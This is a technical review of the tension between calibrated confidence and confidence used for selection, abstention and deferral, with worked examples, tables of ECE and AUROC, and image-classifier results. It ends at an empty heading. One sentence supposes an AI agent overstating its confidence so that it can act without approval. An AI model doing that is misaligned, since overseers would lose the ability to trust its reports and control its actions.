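# Conflicts between calibration and selection when confidence estimates steer decisions

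## Calibration, ranking and the decision threshold

Many AI systems attach a number, called confidence, to each answer to estimate how likely it is to be correct. It may be the probability an image classifier gives its chosen label, a percentage a language model writes beside its reply, or the share of several sampled replies that agree. People read confidence as a probability. A doctor who sees 80% beside a diagnosis wants such diagnoses to be right about 80% of the time. People also use confidence to make choices, such as which scans need a radiologist and which a program can read alone, which of ten draft answers to keep, or when a system should decline to answer. A system can be good for one of these uses and bad for the other. The question is whether training or tuning it for one use makes it worse for the other.

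### Calibration

Confidence is calibrated if, among answers with confidence p, a share p is correct. The usual measure of miscalibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, an analyst sorts the answers into bins by confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and the share of correct answers in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of answers. Suppose half of a system's answers have a confidence of 0.9 and 80% of them are correct, while the other half have a confidence of 0.6 and 60% are correct. The gaps are 0.1 and 0, so the ECE is 0.05. With real data, the ECE also depends on the number of bins and where their edges lie.

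A model can have a low ECE even if it answers most questions incorrectly. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (Grimbly, 2026) describes a model that answers 30% of questions correctly and assigns 30% confidence to every answer. Its ECE is close to zero, but its confidence is useless for telling correct answers from incorrect ones.

### Ranking, coverage and selective risk

The 30% model lacks ranking, which many papers call discrimination. Ranking is how well confidence places correct answers above incorrect ones. The standard measure is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a random correct answer has higher confidence than a random incorrect one. Ties count as one half, so a system that gives every answer the same confidence scores 0.5, which is chance, and one that separates correct from incorrect answers perfectly scores 1. The AUROC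 depends only on the order of the confidences, so halving them all would leave it unchanged but ruin the system's calibration.

Ranking determines how much a system gains from abstaining. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, define a selective classifier as a classifier paired with a scoring function. The system answers if the score reaches a threshold and otherwise abstains, giving no answer. Its coverage is the share of cases it answers, and its selective risk is the error rate on those cases. Raising the threshold lowers coverage, and it also lowers the risk if the ranking is better than random.

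Rabanser and Papernot compare real systems with an ideal that accepts every correct answer before any incorrect one. Under this ideal, a system that is right on 70% of all questions would make no errors until it accepted more than 70% of its answers. Real systems fall short, partly because they rank answers poorly and partly because some outcomes can't be predicted from the input, so no score could sort them.

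Grimbly's measurements on AfriMMLU, a multiple-choice test in English and 16 African languages, show how much poor ranking can reduce the share of questions a model can answer at a given error rate. Across seven language models, confidence had an AUROC of 0.82 in English and 0.60 in the African languages. A model that had to keep its error rate as low as in English could answer only 7.6% of the African-language questions. Poor ranking accounts for only part of that loss, because the models were also less accurate in the African languages.

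### Chow's threshold

The losses assigned to errors and rejections determine the right threshold. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, described the optimum rule for a pattern recognition system that may reject some inputs. Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues (2020), in *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification*, state it in modern form. A wrong answer has a loss of 1, a correct answer has a loss of 0, and a rejection has a loss of c, which is less than one half. If the most likely answer is correct with probability p, answering has an expected loss of 1 − p, so the system should answer when 1 − p is smaller than c, that is, when p exceeds 1 − c.

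Tests of language models often express the same rule in points. A correct answer earns 1, a wrong one loses L, and an abstention earns 0. The expected score from answering is

p × 1 − (1 − p) × L = p(1 + L) − L,

which is positive exactly when p > L/(1 + L). Chow's rejection cost c corresponds to 1/(1 + L). With L = 1 the threshold is 0.5, with L = 4 it is 0.8, and with L = 9 it is 0.9. With L = 0, the way most examinations work, the threshold is zero and guessing always pays.

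Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, run the formula in the other direction. They propose that a test should announce a confidence target t in its instructions and deduct t/(1 − t) points for a mistake, so that answering beats abstaining only above t. (For t = 0.75 the paper prints a penalty of 2. The formula gives 3.)

Some tests already score this way. AA-Omniscience, a set of 6,000 factual questions, uses L = 1. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) note in *AA-Omniscience* that a model that abstained on every question would have scored 0 and ranked fourth among the 36 models they tested. Do Rosario, Younes and Pires (2026), in *Why RAGs Hallucinate*, used L = 4 to compare three commercial products that answer questions from a collection of documents: Google's, OpenAI's and one made by the researchers' employer. Google's product gave the most correct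 answers, 96.8% against 94.8% for OpenAI's, but OpenAI's came first once each error lost four points, by a margin that narrowly missed statistical significance. Google's product almost never abstained, even on questions the documents didn't answer, where the test counted any answer as an error.

Chow's rule can work without calibrated probabilities, as long as each one falls on the correct side of the threshold. As Charoenphakdee and colleagues observe, if the threshold is 0.8, the decision is the same whether p is above 0.88 or above 0.96. A system can therefore make every decision correctly even if its probabilities are badly wrong, and calibration doesn't guarantee good decisions.

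### A worked example

Suppose a model faces 100 questions, and its answer has a 0.9 chance of being correct on the 50 easy ones and a 0.5 chance on the 50 hard ones. A correct answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses four, and a skipped question scores zero, so the threshold for answering is 0.8. The best policy is to answer the easy questions and skip the hard ones, which yields on average 45 correct answers and 5 errors, or 45 − 20 = 25 points.

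Model 1 gives every answer a confidence of 0.7. It is calibrated, since 45 + 25 = 70 of its 100 answers would be correct. But 0.7 is below the 0.8 threshold, so it abstains on every question and scores 0.

Model 2 assigns a confidence of 0.99 to the easy questions and 0.95 to the hard ones. It ranks every easy question above every hard one, but it is overconfident, especially on the hard ones. Both numbers exceed 0.8, so it answers everything, gets 70 right and 30 wrong, and scores 70 − 120 = −50. Keeping only the top half of its answers would reduce coverage from 100% to 50% and selective risk from 30% to 10%, and would raise the score to +25.

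Model 2's confidence scores therefore contain all the information the best policy needs, but the threshold of 0.8 doesn't suit them because they are miscalibrated. Model 1's scores are calibrated but don't help to select cases. *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers* (Perez-Lebel, Varoquaux and colleagues, 2025) gives a general account of both failures. It measures regret, the amount by which a system's decisions fall short of those made with the true probability of each case. Regret has one part due to miscalibration and another due to grouping, which is giving the same confidence to cases whose true probabilities differ. Model 2's regret is 75 points, all from miscalibration, and Model 1's is 25 points, all from grouping.

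Miscalibration regret can be removed by correcting the confidence estimates, replacing 0.99 with 0.9 and 0.95 with 0.5, or by keeping them and moving the threshold to, say, 0.97. Perez-Lebel and colleagues prove that the two repairs give the same decisions as long as the share of correct answers never falls as confidence rises. They also note that both repairs need the same data, because choosing the new threshold requires knowing how often answers at each confidence level are correct. Neither repair helps Model 1, because its constant 0.7 gives no information about which questions are easy. Only a better model, or a further model that looks at the questions themselves, could recover the missing 25 points.

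How much this matters depends on the stakes. With L = 1, the threshold drops to 0.5, and both models answer every question and earn 70 − 30 = 40 points. No policy does better on average, because answering a question with even odds then has an expected score of zero, the same as abstaining.

### Scores that reward both properties

ECE does not detect the fault in Model 1, and AUROC does not detect the fault in Model 2. The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, is sensitive to both. For a single answer, it is the squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome, which is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if not. Lower scores are better.

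The Brier score belongs to the strictly proper scoring rules, whose expected value is best only when the reporter states its true probability. To see why, let the true probability be q and the stated confidence p. The expected score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The reporter cannot change the last term, and the term before it is zero only at p = q, so reporting p = q minimizes the expected score. Some scores that look sensible lack this property. If the score is the absolute difference between confidence and outcome instead of the squared difference, a reporter with q = 0.7 expects 0.7(1 − p) + 0.3p = 0.7 − 0.4p, and does best by claiming certainty (p = 1).

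Brier remarked that forecasters could not game his score, according to the survey *Classifier Calibration* (2021), and later work explained this by splitting the score into parts. *Deep Probability Estimation* (2021) gives a simple version for yes-or-no outcomes, which groups answers by stated confidence. The Brier score is then the sum of two averages over all answers. The first measures calibration and averages the squared gap between a group's confidence and its share of correct answers. The second, refinement, averages the share correct times the share incorrect in each answer's group. Refinement is small when groups are nearly all correct or nearly all incorrect, so the score rewards informative confidence.

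Model 1 has a calibration term of 0 and a refinement term of 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. For Model 2, the calibration term is the average of 0.09² and 0.45², about 0.105, and the refinement term is the average of 0.9 × 0.1 and 0.5 × 0.5, which is 0.17. A forecaster who stated the true probabilities would have a calibration term of 0 and a refinement term of 0.17.

| | Confidence, easy / hard | ECE | AUROC | Brier score | Points with L = 4 |
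|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.7 / 0.7 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.21 | 0 |
| Model 2 | 0.99 / 0.95 | 0.27 | 0.74 | 0.275 | −50 |
| True probabilities | 0.9 / 0.5 | 0 | 0.74 | 0.17 | +25 |

All figures are expected values. Even the true probabilities give an AUROC of only 0.74, because some easy questions are answered incorrectly and half the hard ones correctly, and nobody can predict which.

*Calibration in Context* (Resin, 2026) shows that choosing a method by calibration error alone can favor one that makes predictions worse. The paper reexamines a published comparison of methods for correcting the confidence of image classifiers. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, the method with the best calibration error cut miscalibration to about a seventh of its original value. But it also more than doubled the Brier score and raised the share of misclassified images from 4.9%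 to 11.0%.

The Brier score reflects the loss from decisions, averaged over all thresholds from 0 to 1. Compared with a decision made in hindsight, a wrong answer loses L points and an unnecessary abstention loses 1. Dividing both by 1 + L gives losses of t and 1 − t, where t is the threshold. An incorrect answer with confidence p incurs its loss at every threshold below p, for an average of p²/2. A correct one is withheld at every threshold above p, for an average loss of (1 − p)²/2. Each average is half the answer's Brier score. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (2025) states the general theorem, and adds that the logarithmic score, another strictly proper rule, puts more weight on extreme thresholds. A good Brier score therefore indicates low loss on average across thresholds, but a hospital or company that uses a single threshold may find that the model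 with the better Brier score is no better for its purpose, as happens in the example at L = 1.

### Average calibration and truthful reports

Calibration is a property of groups of answers, so a calibrated score can still be wrong for the individuals in a group. Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2022), in *Beyond calibration*, imagine a calibrated classifier that assigns a cancer risk of 0.6 to a group of patients, 60% of whom have cancer. If everyone in one subgroup had cancer but only 20% of the other did, 0.6 would misstate the risk for every patient even though it matches the rate for the whole group.

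A report is truthful if the stated confidence equals the reporter's own probability for that case. If the classifier could not tell the subgroups apart, 0.6 was its own probability, so the report was truthful, though not very useful. If it could tell them apart and still output 0.6 for everyone, the report was calibrated but untruthful. Truthfulness is therefore a stricter requirement than calibration on average when the reporter's own probabilities are well calibrated. When they are not, a report can be truthful and miscalibrated. A developer who rewards low calibration error in training is therefore not necessarily rewarding truthful reports.

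*A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (Hartline, Hu and Wu, 2025) gives an example in which ECE favours an untruthful forecaster. Suppose the true probabilities of many events are scattered between 1/3 and 2/3, and ECE is computed separately for each distinct value that the forecaster states. A truthful forecaster hardly ever states the same value twice, so each value is compared with a single outcome of 0 or 1, and the gap is at least 1/3. A forecaster who says 0.5 every time has a gap that shrinks towards zero as events accumulate. Coarser bins reduce the problem but don't eliminate it. Hartline and colleagues prove that for all the calibration measures then known, replacing a set of forecasts with their average never increases the measured error, however the events turn out. The Brier score rewards truthful forecasts, but it doesn't measure calibration, because it stays above zero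 even for a perfect forecaster (0.17 in the table).

They also construct a measure of calibration that rewards truthful forecasts when all forecasts are in before any outcome is known. *Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction* (2026) proves that when outcomes arrive one at a time, no measure can do this exactly and still separate calibrated from miscalibrated forecasters. A strategic forecaster can use later events to repair her record. Suppose she has said 50% a hundred times and only 46 of the events have happened. If she then says 50% for eight events she knows are certain, her record at 50% becomes 54 out of 108, which is perfect.

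### Where a conflict can come from

The bottom row of the table, where confidence equals the true probability of each case, contains no conflict. This confidence is calibrated, because a fraction p of the cases with probability p are correct. It also orders the cases as well as any number could, and it lies on the correct side of the threshold for every value of L. If calibration and good decisions conflict in practice, something must have kept the system from producing or using the true probabilities.

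Conflicts between calibration and selection often come from the model. A model that cannot separate easy questions from hard ones cannot estimate the true probability for each question, and an adjustment that improves its decisions may make its confidence less accurate on average. The training objective can also cause the conflict. If it rewards only correct decisions at a threshold of 0.8, estimates of 0.81 and 0.99 receive the same reward, so training does not keep the estimate close to the true probability. Selecting the highest of several noisy estimates introduces another error, because the highest is more likely than the others to be an overestimate, even if the estimates are right on average. An agent may also have an incentive to overstate its confidence, for example if it can act without approval only when it reports high confidence. When a person makes the final decision, they may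 ignore an accurate estimate or rely on it too heavily.

The question is therefore how far optimizing confidence for decisions distorts its calibration, how far optimizing calibration harms the decisions, and how any conflict can be removed. The evidence comes from nine settings. Image classifiers decline uncertain cases, other classifiers are trained together with a rule for deferral (passing a case to an expert), and small language models pass hard questions to larger ones. Clinics can divide scans between an AI and clinicians, or a person can see the AI's confidence before deciding. Developers reward language models for the confidence they state, or for saying they do not know. Some systems generate several answers and keep the most confident, and some AI agents may act on their own only when their confidence is high.

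## Image classifiers that decline uncertain cases

An image classifier usually computes a probability for each possible label, answers with the most probable label, and uses that probability as its confidence. It can abstain when its confidence falls below a threshold. Neural networks often assign high confidence even to their wrong answers, so researchers have developed many ways to calibrate them. Many researchers expected calibrated confidence to be better at catching errors too. This was disputed after Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2022) reported in *Rethinking Confidence Calibration for Failure Prediction* that popular calibration methods mostly made errors harder to detect.

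### Calibration methods that made errors harder to detect

Zhu and colleagues tested five changes to training that earlier work had found to improve calibration. Label smoothing lowers the training target for the correct label to slightly below 1 and spreads the remainder over the other labels. Mixup trains the network on blends of two images, with their labels blended in the same proportions. Focal loss gives less weight to images the network already classifies confidently. CS-KD penalizes differences between the network's predictions for images of the same class, and the L1 method penalizes large raw outputs. The researchers also tested temperature scaling, which adjusts the network's probabilities after training without changing the network itself.

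They trained networks of four designs on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes instead of 10, and repeated each experiment three times. The methods did improve calibration. On CIFAR-10, the ECE of one network, ResNet-110, was 0.041 after standard training, 0.030 with mixup and 0.016 with focal loss. But all five methods lowered the AUROC of all four networks:

| Training on CIFAR-10 | ResNet-110 | WideResNet | DenseNet | ConvMixer |
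|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.908 | 0.932 | 0.929 | 0.920 |
| Focal loss | 0.907 | 0.919 | 0.923 | 0.913 |
| Mixup | 0.869 | 0.912 | 0.912 | 0.903 |
| L1 | 0.872 | 0.911 | 0.914 | 0.884 |
| CS-KD | 0.859 | 0.881 | 0.880 | 0.880 |
| Label smoothing | 0.819 | 0.853 | 0.845 | 0.860 |

Mixup and label smoothing substantially worsened the performance of a system that abstains. Averaged over all levels of coverage, ResNet-110's selective risk rose from 1.0% to 1.5% with mixup and to 2.5% with label smoothing. AUROC fell less on CIFAR-100, where label smoothing lowered ResNet-110's score from 0.850 to 0.829. The pattern was similar on ImageNet, a collection of over 1.2 million images in 1,000 classes, with a network that classified 70.2% of images correctly.

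Methods that improved calibration differed in how much they harmed ranking. Focal loss improved ResNet-110's calibration more than mixup did, and barely reduced its AUROC. The harm from mixup also depended on the threshold. If the threshold is low enough to keep 95% of ResNet-110's correct answers, 45% of its errors get through after standard training and 41% after mixup. Mixup did slightly better on this measure with all four networks on CIFAR-10, although the differences were often no larger than the variation between runs. Its loss of AUROC must therefore come mainly from stricter thresholds, which matter to a system that answers only its most confident cases. On CIFAR-100, mixup reduced the average selective risk of three of the four networks because their higher overall accuracy outweighed any damage to their ranking.

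Zhu and colleagues trace the damage to the way these methods reduce overconfidence, which is by lowering confidence on all images, including those the network classifies correctly. With label smoothing, confidence in correct answers fell during training and came to overlap more with confidence in errors. Lower confidence is a problem only because the methods change how the images rank by confidence. Label smoothing, for example, sets the same target for a clear photograph of a ship as for a blurred one, which removes some of the information about which images are hard.

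Zhu and colleagues add that good calibration requires correct and incorrect answers to be mixed in the right proportions at each level of confidence, whereas error detection works best when they are completely separate. The two goals do not conflict in principle, because a score of 1 for every correct answer and 0 for every error would separate the groups perfectly and also be perfectly calibrated. Mixing is necessary only to the extent that the score cannot tell the groups apart. Zhu and colleagues also say that a better ECE need not mean worse error detection.

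A follow-up paper, *Revisiting Confidence Estimation* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), extends the finding to methods for recognizing images that belong to none of the training classes, such as a photograph of a chair shown to a classifier of animals. Many of these methods also made ordinary misclassifications harder to detect, because they lowered the network's confidence in correct answers about familiar classes. Most of a deployed classifier's errors may well involve familiar classes, so a score tuned to reject images of unfamiliar ones can be a poor guide to when the classifier should abstain.

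### Training methods that improved both

Zhu and colleagues then looked for a training method that would lower confidence on errors but not on correct answers. They chose methods that find flat minima, which are parameter settings where a network's error on the training data is low and stays low if the parameters change slightly. At a sharp minimum, such changes can raise the error considerably. The researchers reasoned that if an answer stays correct despite these changes, the network must score the correct label well above the others, so a network at a flat minimum should have a larger gap in confidence between its correct and incorrect answers.

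Combining two existing techniques, stochastic weight averaging and sharpness-aware minimization, improved both ranking and calibration. The first averages the network's parameters from several points in training. The second trains the network to have a low error even at the worst nearby parameter setting. For ResNet-110 on CIFAR-10, the combination raised AUROC from 0.908 to 0.938 and cut ECE from 0.041 to 0.005. On CIFAR-100, it raised AUROC from 0.850 to 0.872 and cut ECE from 0.157 to 0.034. Ranking, ECE and the Brier score improved in all eight pairings of network and dataset. Ranking also improved on CIFAR-10 images that had been blurred, darkened or otherwise corrupted, where the AUROC of ResNet-110 rose from 0.795 to 0.847.

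An older method in the same comparison, the correctness ranking loss (CRL), helps answer the reverse question of whether training for selection harms calibration. CRL records how often the network has classified each training image correctly so far, and trains it to be more confident on images with better records. Although CRL optimizes the order of the confidences, not their values, it improved both ECE and AUROC in all eight combinations, and cut the ECE of ResNet-110 on CIFAR-10 to 0.017. If a network starts out overconfident on its errors, learning which images are hard can improve both calibration and selection.

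### Two replies

The first reply concerned temperature scaling. A network computes a raw output, called a logit, for each label. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. Temperature scaling first divides all logits by the same number T. A T above 1 evens out the probabilities and lowers confidence, and a T below 1 raises it. Developers choose T on labeled images not used to train the network. Zhu and colleagues found that scaling with a T chosen this way slightly worsened error detection, and that even a T chosen on the test images improved it only negligibly. But according to Rabanser and Papernot, Galil and colleagues (2023) found that temperature scaling can improve selective prediction.

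The second reply was that researchers had been correcting the wrong fault. In *Two Sides of Miscalibration*, Ao, Rueger and Siddharthan (2023) note that ECE uses the absolute gap between confidence and accuracy, so it cannot show whether a model is overconfident or underconfident. They kept the sign of the gap and found that nine of the 13 networks they tested on ImageNet were underconfident on balance, including most of the recent designs. Methods that lower confidence can make such networks worse. Ordinary temperature scaling reduced the ECE of one of them, EfficientNet, only from 0.145 to 0.144. It also turned a Vision Transformer from mildly overconfident to mildly underconfident.

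Ao and colleagues give each class its own temperature, higher for classes on which the network is overconfident and lower for those on which it is underconfident. This reduced EfficientNet's expected calibration error (ECE) to 0.014. They report that the method also improved error detection, and they conclude that calibration can help when it corrects both overconfidence and underconfidence.

Ao and colleagues' argument is partly about a different problem from the one Zhu and colleagues measured. They worry that underconfident correct answers will fall below a fixed threshold and go to human experts unnecessarily. Raising all confidences or lowering the threshold can solve that problem without changing the order of the cases. A method could therefore reduce the experts' workload at a fixed threshold without changing AUROC, in which case both papers would be right.

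### The selective classification gap

Rabanser and Papernot reconcile most of these findings by examining how each kind of calibration affects the order in which a classifier accepts cases. They start from the ideal described in the previous section, a system that accepts all its correct answers before any of its errors. If a classifier answers a fraction *a* of all cases correctly, the ideal accuracy at coverage *c* is 1 when *c* ≤ *a* and *a*/*c* when *c* > *a*. The selective classification gap is the ideal accuracy at a given coverage minus the classifier's actual accuracy at that coverage.

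In the earlier example of 100 questions, half of them easy and half hard, both models answer 70% correctly, so the ideal accuracy at 50% coverage is 100%. Model 2 ranked the easy questions first and achieves 90%, so its gap is 10 percentage points. Model 1 gave every answer the same confidence, so it has to pick half the questions at random. It achieves 70%, and its gap is 30 points.

The two models differ only in ranking error, which Rabanser and Papernot define as

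(average chance of being correct in the best possible selection) − (average chance of being correct in the actual selection),

where both selections have the same size and the best one takes the cases with the highest true chances. Model 2's ranking error is zero. Model 1's is 0.9 − 0.7 = 0.2, or 20 points. The other 10 points of its gap would remain even if it knew the true chance for every question, because nobody can predict which of the easy questions it will get wrong.

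Rabanser and Papernot prove that, with high probability, the measured gap is at most the sum of four terms: ranking error, the randomness of the correct labels, the shortfall of the classifier's answers from the best possible ones, and the sampling error of a finite test set. They add a fifth term for practical faults, such as test data that differ from the training data, or incomplete training. Their printed formula for the shortfall gives zero whenever a two-label classifier predicts the first label, even wrongly, but the bound holds if one uses the shortfall as their text describes it. The sum can exceed the gap. If the questions in the example have two possible answers, Model 1's randomness term is 30 points and its ranking error is 20, which total 50 points, while the gap is 30.

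The list is still useful because each term has different remedies. Cleaner labels reduce the first kind of error, a larger network reduces the second, and only a better order of cases reduces ranking error. Calibration therefore helps selection at a given coverage only if it improves that order.

### What recalibration does to the order

Suppose a developer replaces each confidence s with φ(s), where φ is strictly increasing, so higher confidences stay higher. Accepting the cases with s ≥ t is then the same as accepting those with φ(s) ≥ φ(t). The most confident 50% of cases, or any other share, are the same before and after, so the accuracy at each level of coverage and the gap don't change either. This holds even when the recalibration lowers ECE from 0.2 to zero.

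Recalibration changes how many cases clear a fixed threshold. A company that applies Chow's threshold of 0.8 to overconfident scores will accept too many cases, and recalibration corrects this, but the cases are still ranked in the same order.

Some common calibration methods use functions that are not strictly increasing. Isotonic regression fits the best curve that never decreases, which usually has flat stretches that give neighboring scores the same value. Histogram binning sorts the scores into intervals and replaces each score with the share of correct answers in its interval. Both methods create ties, and the system can then only choose among tied cases at random.

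For example, suppose 100 answers fall into one bin. Half originally had a confidence of 0.97 and are correct 98% of the time, and the other half had a confidence of 0.83 and are correct 82% of the time. Binning gives all of them a confidence of 0.90, which is calibrated, since 49 + 41 = 90 are correct. But if the system can accept only 50 of them, it can no longer identify the better half, and its error rate is 10% instead of 2%. Binning can even reverse the order of two bins if, by chance, the higher one has a lower share of correct answers in the calibration data.

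Temperature scaling is harder to classify, because it acts on all the logits and not just on the final confidence. With two labels, the confidence depends only on the difference between the two logits, so changing T cannot reorder the images. With three or more labels it can. Rabanser and Papernot give an example with logits of (−2, −3, −3) for one image and (0, −0.1, −3) for another:

| | First image | Second image |
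|---|---|---|
| Confidence at T = 1 | 0.576 | 0.512 |
| Confidence at T = 3 | 0.411 | 0.428 |

In the first image, two labels score moderately below the top label, while in the second, one is close behind and the other is far behind. Raising the temperature shifts probability from the top label to lower-scoring ones. Here the first image's top label loses more probability than the second's, so the two images swap ranks.

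Rabanser and Papernot argue that such swaps are rare because two images have equal confidence only at isolated temperatures. But a pair swaps whenever its crossing point lies between 1 and the chosen T, so swaps can be more common than they suggest. Many make little difference, though, because the two images have similar chances of being correct. Experiments provide better evidence that the effect is small, including those in which Zhu and colleagues saw a slight harm and Galil and colleagues saw a gain. The way developers choose T does not ensure that the new order is better.

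Methods that treat each class differently can reorder cases much more, and the new order may be better or worse. Vector scaling, which applies a separate adjustment to each class's logit, consistently lowered AUROC in experiments by Le-Coz and colleagues (2024), as did histogram binning, according to Rabanser and Papernot. The class-by-class temperatures of Ao and colleagues are similar to vector scaling but reportedly improved error detection. Rabanser's doctoral thesis, *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025), which contains an earlier version of the joint paper with Papernot, lists binning and vector scaling among the ways to improve the order. The later version advises against using either for selection.

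### Four confidence scores on CIFAR-100

Rabanser and Papernot tested their account on CIFAR-100 with a small convolutional network and two larger networks. They compared four sources of confidence: the ordinary softmax probability, the same probability after temperature scaling, self-adaptive training, and an ensemble. In self-adaptive training, the network's own predictions gradually revise the labels of uncertain training images. The ensemble averaged the predictions of five networks trained separately from different random starting points. Rabanser gives the full results. Excess risk is the selective classification gap averaged over all levels of coverage.

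| Network | Measure | Softmax | Temperature scaling | Self-adaptive training | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small network | ECE | 0.142 | 0.008 | 0.116 | 0.019 |
| | Excess risk | 0.086 | 0.085 | 0.081 | 0.065 |
| ResNet-18 | ECE | 0.052 | 0.045 | 0.034 | 0.026 |
| | Excess risk | 0.033 | 0.033 | 0.028 | 0.026 |
| WideResNet-50 | ECE | 0.066 | 0.050 | 0.046 | 0.030 |
| | Excess risk | 0.031 | 0.032 | 0.028 | 0.026 |

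Temperature scaling removed almost all of the small network's calibration error but left its excess risk practically unchanged. The ensemble was best for selection with every network. A developer who chose by ECE alone would have picked temperature scaling for the small network and missed nearly all of the improvement in selection that the ensemble offered. With the two larger networks, the ensemble also had the lowest ECE, so choosing by ECE would have picked the best method for selection.

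The comparison does not fully isolate the effect of ranking, because ensembles and self-adaptive training also change the answers, which may explain part of their advantage. Rabanser and Papernot acknowledge that methods that alter training affect accuracy and ranking together. An ensemble of five models takes about five times as much compute to train and run.

A further experiment supports the ranking explanation. The researchers trained a small auxiliary network to predict a ResNet-18 classifier's errors from the classifier's internal features. If the auxiliary network predicts errors better than the classifier's own confidence does, the features contain information about errors that the confidence leaves out. On CIFAR-100, the auxiliary network gained a large advantage over the ordinary and temperature-scaled softmax as training went on, but almost none over self-adaptive training or the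 ensemble. On Stanford Cars, which contains photographs of 196 car models, the ensemble was the only method over which it gained little. On CIFAR-10, it gained little over any of the four methods.

The same test connects ranking to multicalibration, a stricter form of calibration in which a score must be calibrated within each of many overlapping subgroups of cases, not just on average over all of them. Rabanser and Papernot adapt a theorem by Gollakota and colleagues (2025), which shows that an auxiliary network can have a sizable advantage only if the score is miscalibrated in some subgroup that the network can identify. Calibration within finely drawn subgroups forces the score to separate easy cases from hard ones, even though calibration on average may do nothing for selection.

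### Calibration among the accepted cases

Selection could also spoil calibration. A classifier that is calibrated on all images might not be calibrated on the ones it accepts, and users see confidence estimates only for those.

This cannot happen if the score is calibrated at every level and acceptance depends on nothing but the score. Let S be the score of a case, so that P(correct | S = s) = s for every s. Take any score s that the rule accepts. Since the rule looks only at the score, it accepts every case with that score, and learning that such a case was accepted adds no information. Therefore

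P(correct | S = s, accepted) = P(correct | S = s) = s.

The same holds if the system breaks ties by a coin toss, because the coin has no connection with the outcome. The system's accuracy on accepted cases therefore equals its average confidence in them. If a hospital's program accepts all scans with a calibrated score of at least 0.8, and the accepted scans have an average score of 0.93, then 7% of the accepted readings will be wrong on average. The hospital can calculate this error rate before anyone checks the readings.

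Real confidence scores are only roughly calibrated, and selection can concentrate the error. If a classifier is overconfident by 0.1 on the most confident tenth of its cases and perfectly calibrated on the rest, its overall expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.01. If it accepts only that top tenth, the ECE on accepted cases is 0.1. More generally, when ECE is computed separately at each score, the ECE on accepted cases can be as large as the overall ECE divided by the coverage, which is the fraction of cases accepted. A low ECE on a full test set is therefore weak evidence that a system is well calibrated on the cases it answers, if it answers only a few.

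The second condition fails when the decision to accept uses information that is not in the score. Model 1 from the earlier example gives every answer a confidence of 0.7 and is calibrated. If a separate program recognizes the easy questions and accepts only those, 90% of the accepted answers are correct, but their confidence is still 0.7, so better selection has made the confidence miscalibrated for those answers. Basing the confidence on the same information as the selection would fix this by raising it to 0.9. The proof also assumes a rule that judges each case separately, so it does not cover choosing the highest of several scores.

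### Selecting the cases with reliable probabilities

*Calibrated Selective Classification* (Fisch, Jaakkola and Barzilay, 2022) describes a system with a separate selector that abstains when the stated probability is unreliable, even if the answer is likely to be right. The main example is a model that uses a CT scan to estimate the probability that a patient will develop lung cancer within six years. For a patient with a true risk of 30%, the prediction "no cancer" will probably be correct, but a doctor would plan that patient's care differently than if the risk were 1%. An ordinary selective classifier, which keeps the cases with clear outcomes, would tend to drop the patients for whom an accurate probability is most useful.

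Fisch and colleagues require calibration among the accepted cases. If the model assigns a risk of 0.7 to a group of accepted patients, 70% of them should develop cancer. The researchers leave the model unchanged and train a second network, the selector, to accept cases so that the calibration error among them is as small as possible. A minimum coverage, such as 80% of patients, keeps the selector from rejecting almost everyone. They prove that for any model and any required coverage, some selector does at least as well on calibration as accepting all cases, although training may not find it.

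The selector is meant for data that differ from the training data, where a model's probabilities often become unreliable. Since these differences are not known in advance, Fisch and colleagues distort the training images in many ways and train the selector on the resulting datasets. They tested it on image classification and lung cancer risk, with kinds of distortion or natural change absent from its training. Calibration error, summarized over all levels of coverage, was 18% to 25% lower than when selecting by confidence. They acknowledge that the method depends on how well the simulated distortions prepare the selector for real ones.

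The two kinds of selection can disagree about the same patient. Suppose the model correctly estimates a patient's risk of cancer at 50%. A selector that minimizes errors would reject the case, because either prediction is as likely to be wrong as right, but a selector that minimizes calibration error could keep it. Now suppose a scan from an unfamiliar machine leads the model to report a risk of 2% when the true risk is 15%. A confidence threshold would accept the case, and the prediction "no cancer" would usually be correct. A selector trained for calibration should reject it, because the doctor would rely on the 2% estimate.

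## Classifiers trained jointly with a rule for deferring to an expert

A classifier that abstains under Chow's rule compares its confidence with a fixed threshold. If an expert handles the cases on which it abstains, the right threshold varies from case to case, because the expert is better at some cases than at others. Learning to defer trains a single neural network both to classify and to predict when the expert is more likely to be right. The first training method proven to lead to the best deferral rule for tasks with more than two classes often produced estimates above 100% for the probability that the expert was right.

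### The best deferral rule

In *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, Mozannar and Sontag (2020) proposed a method for training a classifier jointly with a rule for deferring to an expert. Each training example consists of an input, its correct label and the expert's label, for instance a chest X-ray, the true diagnosis and a radiologist's reading. The system either predicts one of K classes or defers. It errs if it predicts the wrong class, or if it defers and the expert is wrong.

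For a given input, let q_k be the probability that class k is correct and e the probability that the expert is correct. Predicting class k has an expected error of 1 − q_k and deferring has an expected error of 1 − e, so the best rule is to defer when e is higher than the largest q_k. Chow's rule is the special case in which e is the same for every input. The expert may have information that isn't in the network's input, such as a patient's history, in which case e is the expert's average accuracy over all cases with the same input.

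One could train a classifier, train a second model to predict when the expert is right, and compare the two. Mozannar and Sontag explain how this can fail if the classifier is too simple to handle every case. In their example, the data contain two groups, and the expert classifies the larger one perfectly. A linear classifier trained to fit both groups fits neither well, but one that ignored the larger group could do well on the smaller. Joint training is meant to let the classifier specialize in this way.

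### The softmax loss

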